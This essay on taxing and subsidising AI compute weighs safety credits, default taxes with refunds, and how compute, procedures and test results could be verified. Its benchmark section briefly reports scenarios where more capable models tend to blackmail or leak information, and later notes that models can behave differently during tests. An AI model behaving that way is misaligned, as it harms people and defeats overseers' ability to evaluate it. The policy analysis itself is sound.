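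A developer can relabel capability work as safety work without lying, because the boundary between the two can be unclear. Faivre and Cen find an unclear boundary even in the cruder question of which electricity use counts as AI-related. They ask whether the electricity used for a search should count, since search results generate data that later trains AI models.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

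A government that doesn't trust labels could reward something it can count, such as safety staff, published papers or scores on safety tests. A later paper by Holmström and Paul Milgrom, *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), examines this kind of reward in jobs where an employer can measure only some of the work. If the measured and unmeasured parts compete for the same hours, a stronger reward for the measured part draws effort away from the other. Teachers paid according to test scores, for example, will spend more time on what the test covers and less on curiosity or clear thinking. The employer may do better to pay a flat salary if the employee would do some of the unmeasured work anyway.

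George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) examines how strongly to tie rewards to an imperfect but useful measure. Strong rewards are justified only if the actions that raise the measure most are also the ones that improve the true result most. It isn't enough for the measure to be high when the true result is good.

Suppose a developer has two safety projects. An hour of tuning a model for a safety test adds 3 points to the score and 1 unit of true safety. An hour of searching for hidden flaws adds 1 point to the score and 3 units of true safety. Spending h hours on either project costs h²/2, so each further hour costs more than the last. If the government could pay 1 for each unit of true safety, the developer would spend 1 hour tuning and 3 hours searching, for a net gain (true safety minus cost) of 5. If it pays 1 for each point on the score, the developer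 spends 3 hours tuning and 1 hour searching, and the net gain is 1. The best rate is 0.6 per point, which gives a net gain of 1.8, or 36 percent of the gain from paying for true safety directly. Above 1.2 per point, the net gain is negative.

Safety headcount is the easiest of these measures to inflate, because a company can change job titles. Extra staff also achieve little without chips. Rewarding papers favours quick, publishable results over slow checks of unreleased models. Rewarding either measure would still pay for some real work, and a modest reward might be worthwhile. But the risk of distortion grows with the size of the reward, and a tax meant to correct harm on this scale would have to be large.

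Holmström and Milgrom also offer some support for the targeted tax. An employer who can't measure a task can encourage it by making competing tasks less attractive. A tax on capability compute does this for safety effort if capability and safety work compete for scarce researchers or chips. This effect is absent from the model of Jensen and colleagues, where developers can buy as much compute as they want at the going price, but chips are currently scarce.

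### What safety tests measure

Test scores seem like the best basis for a reward because they measure the model itself and not the money spent on it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether popular safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of safe behaviour, measure anything other than general ability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, the weighted average that best captures the differences among models. This score accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the test results. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score.

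Many of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. MT-Bench, which has a language model grade answers to 80 multi-part questions, had a correlation of 79 percent with capability and 80 percent with the compute used in training. Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had a correlation of 62 percent with both capability and compute. Ren and colleagues treat anything under 40 percent as low. For comparison, two American school mathematics tests, the SAT and the ACT, have a correlation of 82 percent with each other.

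A credit based on MT-Bench would go mostly to whoever had used the most training compute, refunding much of what a compute tax had collected. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are easy to criticize, though, because they measure or approximate how much people like a model's answers, which few would treat as a measure of disaster risk. Ren and colleagues also don't claim that the benchmarks with low correlations to capability are good. Their more useful finding for a regulator is that it was hard to guess in advance which benchmarks would correlate with capability.

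Later studies find that the link depends on what the benchmark gives credit for. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether a recorded series of actions was safe. Its headline score rewards catching unsafe records but gives no direct credit for recognising safe ones. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. Models with more general knowledge did better on a version of the score that counted both kinds of mistake (correlation 0.71), but they were hardly better at recognising safe records (0.16).

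Wang and colleagues also found the opposite relationship in fictional scenarios that gave a model the opportunity to blackmail somebody or leak information. There, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. Rankings also varied between benchmarks, and a model near the top of one could be near the bottom of another. Among the first seven models, recognising safe records appeared to trade off strongly against refusing harmful tasks, but this pattern vanished when the sample grew to 18. A tax authority that had chosen its benchmark based on those seven models would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

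*LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests computer-use agents on long tasks, reports that more capable models are generally safer, though some still act on unchecked assumptions. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on human rights in everyday life, finds almost no such gain within two families of models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on average safety. The 2024 result therefore does not hold in general. A regulator would need to check each benchmark separately, and again after developers had begun training for it.

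Even a perfect score would leave out the greater harm that more capable models could do. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), GPT-5 may deserve a worse safety rating than GPT-2 because it can help with weapon design, which GPT-2 cannot do.

### Research that does both

The hardest case is a project that honestly serves both purposes. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work. Suppose a project directly raises a developer's safety odds by 10 percent and makes its models 8 percent more capable. At θ = 0.5, the extra capability offsets less than half of the gain, leaving the odds 5.9 percent higher. At θ = 1.5, it offsets more than the whole gain, leaving the odds 2 percent lower. The project deserves a credit in the first case and a tax in the second, but the tax office can't tell which case applies by examining the project.

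The developer wants to do this project in either case. If its rival makes no progress, 8 percent more capability raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 52 percent. A credit for such work would largely pay companies for work they would have done anyway.

One response is to tax mixed research at a fraction of the full rate. In modelling its proposal, the AI Futures Project assumes that safety research using 25 percent of a company's compute advances capability as much as a further 5 percent spent directly on capability work. On that assumption, safety compute should be taxed at a fifth of the capability rate. The figure is assumed rather than measured, and a flat fraction would encourage developers to choose the safety projects that most advance capability.

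### What the proposals would condition on

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), among the most specific proposals, would give developers a tax credit worth 25 percent of their spending on security research and responsible development. To qualify, a developer must spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings, with redactions for security, and maintain a public policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group would press Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget reconciliation bill. Faivre and Cen point out that tax measures can pass the Senate through reconciliation with a simple majority.

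The credit depends on declared spending in eight areas, including data privacy, fairness and collaboration between people and AI. These may be worth supporting, but they have little to do with disasters, and a company could earn the full credit without working on the problems that worry Jensen or Gan. The growth condition is also weak because the industry is expanding so quickly. A company that quadrupled its total compute spending while raising its safety spending by 1 percent would qualify, although safety's share of the total would fall by almost three quarters.

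The size of the subsidy is also unclear. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of a company that earns $1 billion and spends $40 million on qualifying research. The 25 percent rate gives $10 million, which the paper describes as income exempt from tax. A true credit would reduce the company's tax bill by the full $10 million. Exempting $10 million of income, at the American corporate rate of 21 percent, would reduce it by only $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of the research spending instead of 25.

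The publication rule is the best part of the design. Haykel notes that it would let outsiders judge whether the credit was paying for meaningful research, which they can't tell from a spending total.

*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, *SMU Law Review*, 2026) proposes combining a credit for safety research with incentives for people who buy secure AI products. The proposal would also recapture tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel chose this mixture partly for political reasons. Many American policymakers see AI as a race against China, and a credit can make safety research profitable "without making capability research unprofitable". The drawback in the race model is that a safety credit leads developers to do more capability work than before.

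Each part of the plan would rely on different evidence. Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed an early draft of *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), describes a research credit tied to verifiable spending in broad categories such as alignment research and testing against attacks. The credit is modelled on the American one for developing drugs for rare diseases. Buyers would get a credit for products that meet standards from official bodies, and safety failures would trigger surcharges and recapture. The draft accepts that genuine safety effort is hard to distinguish from superficial effort, but argues that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability work. It suggests that the tax authority could use its experience with research credits, require detailed documentation and rely on emerging industry benchmarks.

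The comparison with drugs is imperfect because alignment research has no equivalent of a drug trial. A drug company has to show a regulator that its product works before selling it, so the credit pays for research that somebody will eventually test. Recapture partly makes up for the lack of a trial, because a developer whose system fails loses its credits. But, like liability, it works only if the developer can still pay.

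A general research credit can also weaken a safety credit. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) supports OpenAI's request that the Treasury update a rule on computing under the general American research credit. If the change made more AI research eligible, it would lower the cost of both capability and safety work, and so reduce the relative advantage of any special credit for safety.

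The Stanford economist Charles Jones ends *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* (2025) by asking, "Should we tax GPUs and use the revenue to fund safety research?" GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing, and the tax on them would be the same whether they were used for capability or safety work. Developers therefore couldn't lower their tax by relabelling capability work as safety work. Grantmakers would have to decide what counts as safety research, but they can at least read a proposal before funding it.

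In the two-developer example at θ = 0.5, the tax raises risk, and publicly funded research would have to make every unit of safety compute about 19 percent more productive just to bring risk back to where it started. At θ = 1.5, the tax doesn't raise risk, so any gain from the research would be a net improvement.

Jones's paper is mainly about how much to spend on reducing the risk. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level averaged 8.1 percent of national income, although it was zero in a third of them because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. In Gilson (2026), Jones puts the minimum at 1 percent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. It would be hard to raise this much from a chip tax on frontier developers alone. At the rate Anthropic was spending in the autumn of 2026, a 100 percent tax on its compute would bring in at most $40 billion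 a year, even if Anthropic didn't cut its purchases.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes instead that the government specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and, once they pass a threshold, create incentives to move compute and talent into deployment or safety research. The government would have to classify activities by risk, which is more relevant than counting chips but much harder.

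The AI Futures Project tries to avoid the question of what counts as safety. Under its proposal, companies would have to devote a minimum share of their compute, eventually about 25 percent, to transparent safety research or donate it to outside safety organisations. Auditors would check mainly that the company had published the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would fund all of the work but share the benefit with all its competitors, so it would have little reason to try.

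Publication weakens the contest between developers more than it reduces the hazard. If one developer publishes a better training method, the odds of winning don't change much, but all developers' models become more capable and, if θ is above zero, harder to keep safe. The AI Futures Project would therefore begin with about 5 percent, a share small enough to do little damage even if all of it went to capability work, and raise it once the rules seemed to be producing real safety research. Gan gives a reason not to wait too long, which is that safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come. In Gan's scenario, a rule that takes extra safety compute from customers and spends relatively more of it early lowers the chance of disaster from 75 to 51 percent. The two positions are compatible if the trial period comes before AI can automate its own development, and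 conflict if it comes after.

The rule also has the flaw that Holmström and Milgrom describe, because it rewards safety work that a company can publish. The AI Futures Project admits that companies might keep their most advanced code out of these experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less relevant to the models that matter. It proposes letting safety researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold more.

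The project lists taxes and subsidies among the ways to enforce such a target. A government could, for example, tax all research compute except the part whose results the developer publishes. A developer that relabelled capability work as safety work would then have to publish the results to avoid the tax. At a tax of $32 billion a unit, a company would publish a capability result if keeping it secret were worth $5 billion, but would pay the tax if secrecy were worth $50 billion. The tax would therefore still fall on the secrets that matter most in the race. It would also fall on a developer that used its chips to monitor its own AI agents for sabotage, since that work leaves little to publish.

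## High default taxes with refunds for proven safety

If a government taxes all research compute except the part whose results a developer publishes, the developer has to show that it deserves the exemption. A default tax with refunds applies this burden of proof generally. The government taxes every developer as if the worst were true of it, then refunds the tax to the extent that the developer proves otherwise. The tax office no longer has to show that a safety label is false, because a developer that offers no proof pays the full tax. Swierzbinski's *Guilty until Proven Innocent* (1994), which studies regulation that is costly to enforce, takes its title from this principle.

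### How a tax and a refund add up to a tax on harm

Bottle deposits work this way. Suppose a littered bottle does 10 cents of harm. A tax on littering can't be enforced, because nobody can watch every drinker. But a shop can charge an extra 10 cents for every bottle and refund it when the bottle comes back. People who return their bottles then pay nothing extra, and people who litter pay 10 cents, as they would under a littering tax.

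*The Case for a Two-Part Instrument* (Fullerton and Wolverton, 1997) generalised the idea by combining a presumptive tax, which treats all production as dirty or all goods as future waste, with a subsidy for cleaner production or recycling. Together they are equivalent to a first-best tax on the dirty activity, without anyone having to measure that activity. The tax and the subsidy can differ in size and apply to different goods.

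For a factory that makes a product from a clean input and some pollution, Fullerton and Wolverton (2000), in *Two Generalizations of a Deposit-Refund System*, give the two rates:

tax per unit of product = D/q_d

subsidy per unit of clean input = D × q_c/q_d

D is the harm from one more unit of pollution. q_d is the number of extra products the factory can make by emitting one more unit, and q_c is the number it can make with one more unit of the clean input. If D is $6, q_d is 2 and q_c is 1, the tax is $3 per product and the refund is $3 per unit of clean input. A factory that emits one more unit makes two more products and pays $6 in tax, which equals the harm. A factory that adds a unit of clean input makes one more product, pays $3 in tax and gets $3 back.

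The presumptive tax and the subsidy are both necessary. A first-best tax pushes factories toward the clean input and raises the price of the product, so customers buy less. The subsidy alone would also push factories toward the clean input, but it would make the product cheaper, and the presumptive tax corrects that.

The result holds for competitive firms whose output doubles when they double every input. *The Two-Part Instrument in a Second-Best World* (Fullerton and Wolverton, 2003) lists several ways it can fail. The government must be able to enforce the tax on the product, which is difficult where small firms trade informally. The subsidy has to reach every clean input, and the right subsidy differs between firms that use different methods. If an industry emits several pollutants, the tax has to reflect the worst one, with partial refunds for the rest. A large refund may also tempt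 people to steal waste and hand it in.

Deposits of this kind already exist for motor oil, tyres and car batteries. Mining is a closer parallel to AI. A mining company pays a bond before it starts digging, on the assumption that it will leave a certain amount of hazardous waste, and gets money back according to how much it cleans up. The government therefore holds the money before the damage occurs, whereas it might not be able to collect if it had to sue afterwards.

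A default tax with refunds spares the government from observing the dirty activity, but somebody still has to observe the clean one. Returned bottles are easy to observe because they arrive at a counter, unlike scattered litter. A developer's safety effort, however, is about as hard to observe as its neglect of safety. If the tax office gave refunds for whatever compute a developer called safety work, this would be equivalent to taxing declared capability work. Developers would have a reason to relabel capability work as safety work, just as refunds on waste give people a reason to steal it.

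### Certify or pay the average

The refund could instead depend on evidence of harm. In *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument* (Cicala, Hémous and Olsen, 2023), the government knows how much an industry pollutes in total and how much each firm produces, but not which firms are dirty. Each firm can either prove its own pollution and pay for the harm, or pay a rate based on the average harm of all the firms that don't provide proof. The government calculates that average from the pollution left after subtracting the proven amount from the total.

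Suppose four AI developers use the same amount of compute and cause harm of 2, 4, 6 and 8 dollars per unit. If none of them certifies, they all pay the average, 5 dollars per unit. If certificates are free, the developers at 2 and 4 certify to pay less, which raises the average for the other two to 7. The developer at 6 then certifies as well. The developer at 8 pays 8 and has no reason to certify, because the government can already infer its harm from its lack of a certificate. Each developer ends up paying for its own harm, even though the government initially knew only the total. Economists call this unravelling.

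Now suppose a certificate costs 1.5 per unit of compute. At the opening rate of 5, the developer at 2 certifies because it would pay only 3.5 in total, but the developer at 4 would pay 5.5 and does not. The default then rises to 6, the average for the remaining three, and the developer at 4 certifies. The default for the last two becomes 7. The developer at 6 would pay 7.5 with a certificate, so the process stops, and the developers at 6 and 8 both pay 7.

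These rates are much closer to the true harms than a flat 5 was, but the scheme can still waste money. Suppose each developer would use 12 units of compute if untaxed, and one unit less for every dollar of tax per unit. The value of the compute to the developers, minus the harm and the cost of certificates, is $98 under the flat tax and $108 with free certificates. If certificates cost 1.5, it falls to about $82. Certifying lowers a developer's tax bill, but the government or the developer's rivals have to cover most of that saving, while the inspection uses up real resources.

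Cicala and colleagues conclude that firms certify too much when certificates are costly, and that the government should charge a fee for certifying. González (2011) had reached a similar view in *Certification as a Rationale for Voluntary Agreements*. In González's numerical example, where firms certify before the tax begins, the option to certify makes society worse off whenever fewer than about half of the firms use it.

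Safety work can reverse this conclusion. Suppose a developer could remove $2 of harm per unit of compute by spending 50 cents. A silent developer in a large industry would not do so, because its own improvement would hardly affect the average. A certified developer would save $1.50 net, exactly the cost of the certificate, and the total in the example would return to $108. A costly certificate is worth having only if it leads to enough safety work that would not otherwise happen.

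Sweden has run a similar scheme since 1992, charging large power and industrial plants for the nitrogen oxides they emit. Plants with approved measuring equipment can pay for their measured emissions, while others pay as if they emitted a fixed amount per unit of fuel. According to the OECD's *The Swedish Tax on Nitrogen Oxide Emissions*, the revenue goes back to the plants in proportion to the energy they produce, so cleaner plants gain overall. The Swedish Environmental Protection Agency (2026) was still revising its rules on measuring equipment in March.

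### The methane estimate

Cicala and colleagues applied their scheme to oil and gas wells in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, which leak methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. Using 2019 production records for roughly 3,000 sites, they assigned each site a leak rate drawn from field measurements of a random sample of wells. In that sample, 15 percent of the sites caused 70 percent of the emissions. They simulated how drillers would respond to a tax of $1,500 per ton of methane, the estimated harm from each ton.

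| | Tax on output at the average harm | Tax on each site's own emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in methane, approximate formula | 4% | 80% |
| Cut in methane, exact calculation | not given | 54% |
| Net benefit to society | $0.06 billion | $1.2 to $1.3 billion |

The 80 percent figure is too high. The approximate formula assumes that harm is small compared with the value of the oil and gas, and for the leakiest wells it in effect counts a negative number of wells. The exact calculation avoids this but needs extra assumptions about costs.

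About 65 percent of sites would certify in the first round, but society would gain almost nothing, because these were the clean sites and the others would still pay the old rate. Raising the default to the average of the remaining sites would lead another 20 percent to certify and add about $300 million in benefits. A government that offered certificates but never raised the default would therefore pay for many inspections and get little in return. Certifying every site would yield a gain of about $425,000 per site, against inspection costs of at most about $100,000.

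Nobody has tried this tax on the Permian, and another model gives a far smaller effect. Harvard's Salata Institute (2026) reports an estimate that a $1,500 tax would cut the basin's methane from oil and gas production by at most 7 percent, and by less when gas pipelines are congested. A driller with nowhere to send its gas has few ways to respond. The value of proof therefore depends on what firms can do once they have a reason to act, which for AI developers depends on how productive safety effort is.

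The House of Representatives passed a methane fee in 2021 that drew on the scheme. The version that became law instead estimates each site's leaks from the type of equipment there, so a driller gains nothing by fixing a leak that the formula doesn't count.

### A default rate when nobody knows the total

The scheme sets the default tax using the total risk that AI developers create. Nobody can measure that total, whereas scientists can measure the methane over an oil field. Guessing too low is worse than guessing too high. Suppose certificates are free and four developers' harms add up to 20, but the government believes they add up to 12. It starts with a default of 3. Only the developer whose harm is 2 certifies, the default rises to 3.33, and unravelling stops there. The other three pay 3.33 each, although their harm averages 6. If the government instead believes the total is 40, it sets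 a default of 10, and all four certify and pay the right amount.

A default tax that is too high is harmless as long as proof of safety is cheap and reliable. The government would not need to know the average risk and could base the default on the worst conduct that experts consider plausible. The European Union's draft rules for its carbon charge on imports set a less severe default for foreign producers without certificates, at average emissions plus a mark-up. When proof is expensive, a high default wastes money on certificates and punishes careful developers who cannot document their care.

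The dispute over the total remains, because certified developers must also pay a rate. Certificates could limit it by stating each developer's risk relative to the default. A developer with half the presumed risk would get half its tax back, whatever the presumed risk was. Politicians could then argue about the general level of the tax while inspectors compared developers with one another. If the level were wrong, every developer would pay too much or too little by the same proportion, but safer ones would still pay less.

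Certificates could also change what everyone believes about total harm. González illustrates this with firms whose harms range from 0 to 1 and are expected to average one half. The firms are either mostly clean or mostly dirty, and nobody knows which. Once a few of the cleanest firms certify, the regulator can tell which is true, and the default tax either falls to about one third or rises to about two thirds. In AI, the first developer to open itself to inspection might reveal how dangerous the whole technology is, so no developer could predict the default tax it would face if it didn't certify.

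A market might help to estimate the harm. *Informationally Efficient Climate Policy* (Lemoine, 2022) proposes a deposit-refund instrument called carbon shares and shows that, in a limiting case, it gathers the knowledge about climate damage scattered through the economy. But traders can learn from climate damage as it builds up year by year, while a single AI disaster might come without any such warning.

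### Three or four rivals

Cicala and colleagues assume a large number of competing firms, each too small to affect the default by itself. In an industry with four developers, each certificate raises the tax on the developers that haven't certified, and a developer in a race may want to raise its rivals' taxes. In the earlier example, certificates cost 1.5 and the developers at 6 and 8 both pay 7. If the developer at 6 certified, its own cost would rise by 50 cents a unit and its rival's tax by a dollar. It will certify if slowing that rival is worth the extra 50 cents, so unravelling may go further among a few rivals than in a crowded industry.

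Developers might also agree not to certify. If none certifies, the four pay a combined $20 per unit. If the developers at 2 and 4 certify, the total rises to $23, including the certificates, and the developers at 6 and 8 each pay $2 more. Only the developer at 2 has a reason to certify first, so the developers at 6 and 8 could secretly pay it a little more than $1.50 per unit to keep all four from certifying, and still save money. Rivalry makes such a deal more expensive, because the safest developer would also be giving up an advantage in the race.

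If two developers are close rivals, a certificate that slightly lowers one's tax might also make the race more dangerous, even if that developer really is the safer one. Small discounts can have this effect in Jensen and colleagues' model.

Some rival AI developers may be abroad. Cicala and colleagues extend the scheme to steel that Brazil sells to rich countries, where exporters can prove their emissions or pay a tariff based on the average. A well-designed version achieves nearly three quarters of the benefit of a worldwide carbon tax. With no limits on who may certify, it does slightly worse than an ordinary carbon tariff, because clean mills export while dirty mills expand to supply Brazil. Similarly, if a government taxed foreign AI developers' access to its customers, the safest developers could enter its market while the others served the rest of the world.

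### Truthful certificates and developers who can pay

González's model requires that the regulator have the power to tax and that firms be able to prove how clean they are. Without proof, every firm would claim to be the cleanest. If the government knows the total harm, it has some protection against false certificates. For example, if the developer whose harm is 8 obtains a certificate for 2 and the others certify honestly, the certificates add up to 14, and the government knows that someone has understated their harm by 6, but not who. For AI there is no measured total to compare the certificates with, so false ones could go unnoticed until a disaster.

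The cost of inspection is also uncertain. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a visit to a well site costs about $600. A serious examination of an AI company would cost far more, but the tax at stake would be far larger too, so the cost of certificates may matter less than their reliability.

A developer also has to be able to pay the default tax. If the government presumed a 2% yearly risk of a disaster causing $10 trillion in harm, it would charge $200 billion a year, more than Anthropic has on hand. Unlike liability, though, a default tax is due in advance, so a developer that can neither prove its safety nor pay has to stop, which makes a tax that high effectively a licensing requirement.

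A government might not actually charge the high default tax. In González's model, the regulator cannot credibly threaten a very high default because it would prefer to lower the rate if firms stayed silent. A government that regards its leading AI company as a national asset would be strongly tempted to lower it, and the company would know this.

### Pass marks and grades

Certificates can separate safe developers from unsafe ones, and they can also reward a developer for becoming safer. A pass-or-fail certificate only separates them, because every developer that meets the standard pays the same lower tax rate and gains nothing from further safety effort. In the model of Cicala and colleagues, the certificate does both, because the tax falls with each unit of pollution that a firm removes. A certified firm therefore cuts pollution until the next cut would cost more than the tax it saves.

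In this example, which leaves out the cost of certificates, each of the four developers can reduce its harm per unit by x dollars at a cost of x²/4 dollars. Under a graded certificate, the tax falls by a dollar for each dollar of harm removed, so every developer removes $2 of harm at a cost of $1. The table's second column instead uses a single pass mark at 5, which saves a developer $2 in tax.

| Harm with no extra effort | Harm with a pass mark at 5 | Harm with four marks | Harm with a fully graded certificate |
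|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Total: 20 | 19 | 14 | 12 |

The pass mark changes the behaviour of only one developer, the one at 6, which spends 0.25 to reach 5 and stops there. The developers at 2 and 4 have already passed. The developer at 8 does nothing, because it would have to spend 2.25 to save 2.

That developer's case is a reasonable argument for pass marks. A developer just short of the standard has a strong incentive to improve, and with only three or four developers, one of them may cause much of the danger. A larger reward would also motivate developers further from the standard. If passing saved 3 instead of 2, the developer at 8 would pass too. If inspections were somewhat unpredictable, developers just above the mark would also have a reason to build in a margin of safety. The government could then raise the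 mark from year to year. But to put the mark near the developers, it would have to know roughly where they stood, which is the information the certificates were supposed to provide.

Several marks come closer to a fully graded certificate. The table's third column puts marks at 6.5, 4.5, 2.5 and 0.5, each worth 2 in tax, and together they achieve three quarters of the reduction in harm that full grading does. The organisation MiQ has developed a certificate of this kind for natural gas. Energy Monitor reports that independent auditors examine a producer's methane emissions, and the gas then receives a letter grade, with A for the lowest emissions.

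Grading developers is harder for inspectors than applying a pass mark, which only requires them to decide whether a developer's risk is above or below one line. To grade, they have to judge how much two developers differ in risk, and whether a developer has become safer since the last inspection or only better at being inspected.

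## What verification would have to establish

Inspectors who cannot grade a developer's risk may still be able to count its chips or check that it ran the tests it promised. Each of these facts could support some kind of tax if outsiders can verify it and the tax office can convert it into a bill that would survive an appeal. The facts most informative about safety are generally the hardest to verify. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to verify.

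| What the tax depends on | Main error | Tax it would permit |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Treats careful and careless developers alike | Uniform compute tax |
| Kind of workload | Some training resembles service to customers | Separate rates for training and inference |
| Share of compute going to safety work | Small mistakes in sorting swamp a small share | Tax on capability work, or credit for safety work |
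| Whether the developer followed set procedures | A developer can complete every step and learn little | Surcharge for each missed step |
| Measured model behaviour | Tests miss rare failures and untried situations | Rate that varies with test results |
| Estimated risk of a disaster | Depends on assumptions that nobody can test | First-best tax on expected harm |

### Chips and workloads

A tax office could estimate a developer's total compute from records that other companies already keep. Chip makers record their sales, cloud providers record what they rent out, and electricity suppliers record how much power each data centre draws. If a developer declares 100,000 chips and its suppliers' records add up to 130,000, the tax office can find the discrepancy without inspecting the developer's data centres.

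*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a stricter version, from the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China to pause AI development together. Each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters. The pause would begin in 2035, so nobody has yet had to make these inspections work.

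Chips differ in speed, so a tax would need a common unit, such as operations per second. The tax office would also have to choose between taxing the chips a developer has and taxing the hours it uses them. Chips are easier to count than hours, but under a tax on chips, a developer that ran its chips 60 percent of the time would pay the same total as one that ran the same chips constantly, and about 1.7 times as much per hour of use.

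Separate rates for training and inference would require knowing which of the two a developer's compute was used for, and cloud providers are well placed to supply that information. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The tax is meant to replace revenue that governments would lose if AI displaced workers, and it would fall on final customers, so it is not designed to discourage capability work. Its verification method could still be used for other taxes. They point out that cloud companies already record each customer's compute and type of job. The cloud company would first compare its own records with the number of tokens the developer reports. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the developer's systems from the inside.

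The check loses much of its value when one company is both the cloud provider and the developer, as Google is. Irwin and colleagues would hold such a company to the same requirements, but it would then be auditing itself.

The line between training and inference is also less clear than it sounds. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and then trains on the attempts that succeeded. Producing the attempts can take a large part of the compute, and it is the same operation as answering a customer. Anthropic spends almost $10 billion a quarter. At that rate, if training compute were taxed at 100 percent and inference were untaxed, reclassifying 1 percent of its compute from training to inference would cut its tax by about $100 million a quarter.

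Evidence could also come from the chips. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer keeps a full record of the training run, and inspectors check that the record reproduces the fingerprints from a sample of chips. The sample can be fairly small. If 1 percent of a developer's chips were doing undeclared work, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those chips (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This assumes the list they sample from includes every chip.

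Some data-centre chips can already prove cryptographically that they are genuine and run approved firmware, a feature that chip makers added to protect customers' secrets. Using chips to verify whole training runs remains a research proposal. Even if it worked perfectly, it would show only that a run took place as the developer described it. The evidence would be the same whether the developer trained the model to study deception or to sell it.

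### How much of the work is for safety

Dividing research compute into capability and safety work therefore requires someone to judge what each job is for. An auditor could draw jobs at random from a developer's logs and have experts classify them. The sampling itself would cause little error. If the true safety share were 6 percent, Anthropic's figure for its week in July, a sample of 10,000 jobs of equal size would usually give an estimate within half a percentage point.

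Classification errors distort the reported safety share far more, because capability jobs greatly outnumber safety jobs. Suppose the experts recognise every safety job but also accept 5 percent of the capability jobs as safety work. They will report a safety share of 10.7 percent, which is the true 6 percent plus 5 percent of the other 94. A developer that did no safety work would still be credited with 5 percent. To keep the overstatement below one percentage point, the experts could misclassify only about one capability job in a hundred.

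For every $10 billion of research compute, these errors would add $470 million to the spending that earned a safety credit or escaped a tax on capability work, even without any deliberate relabelling.

### Procedures and test results

It is easier to establish whether a developer kept a commitment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. An auditor can check whether a required test took place before a release, who signed it off, and whether anybody overruled them. Accountants have long done this sort of audit. One that is common in the software industry, SOC 2, examines a company's controls over things like security and privacy. Desai (2026), whose firm sells audits of this general type, welcomes in *Schellman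 CEO* a new service that combines SOC 2 with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

Procedures leave ordinary evidence, such as emails. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report about OpenAI in the months before an incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. An auditor with access to those emails could have seen the problem without any advance in the science of AI safety.

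A tax could add a surcharge for each step a developer missed. If a security review lowered the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points, the right surcharge for skipping it would be $1 billion. But that is the value of a review done well, and a hurried review would produce the same signature. Under most frameworks, developers also write their own lists of steps, so a developer with an undemanding list would face fewer surcharges. A tax would need a common list, which someone would have to update as models changed.

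Test results come closer to what the tax is for, because they describe the model itself. If evaluators run a model through 10,000 trials and see no serious failures, they can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, because the upper limit after n clean trials is roughly 3/n. Anthropic's AI agents took more than a billion monitored actions in August 2026, so a failure that occurred once in a million actions would happen about a thousand times a month. Evaluators would need about 3 million clean trials to rule out a rate that high, and the result would hold only for the situations they had thought to try. Models can also behave differently during tests, which Bengio and colleagues give as a reason safety testing before release has become less reliable.

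Outside evaluators already test some models, but *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko's article in *Scientific American*, reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. Amodei had proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies and giving them the right to publish. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, since an auditor given a million documents can do no more than one given none. Chiodo also wants the audit team to have an expert for every role on the development team. That would make good audits expensive, and there may not be enough qualified people to do them.

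Auditors who share an office with the staff may adopt the company's point of view too easily. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from published findings, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. For a tax, these redactions would matter more to the courts than to the public. A developer that appealed against a bill of several billion dollars would be entitled to see the evidence for it, and so might rivals that thought the bill too low. The government would need a way to hear such cases in private, as courts sometimes do with trade secrets.

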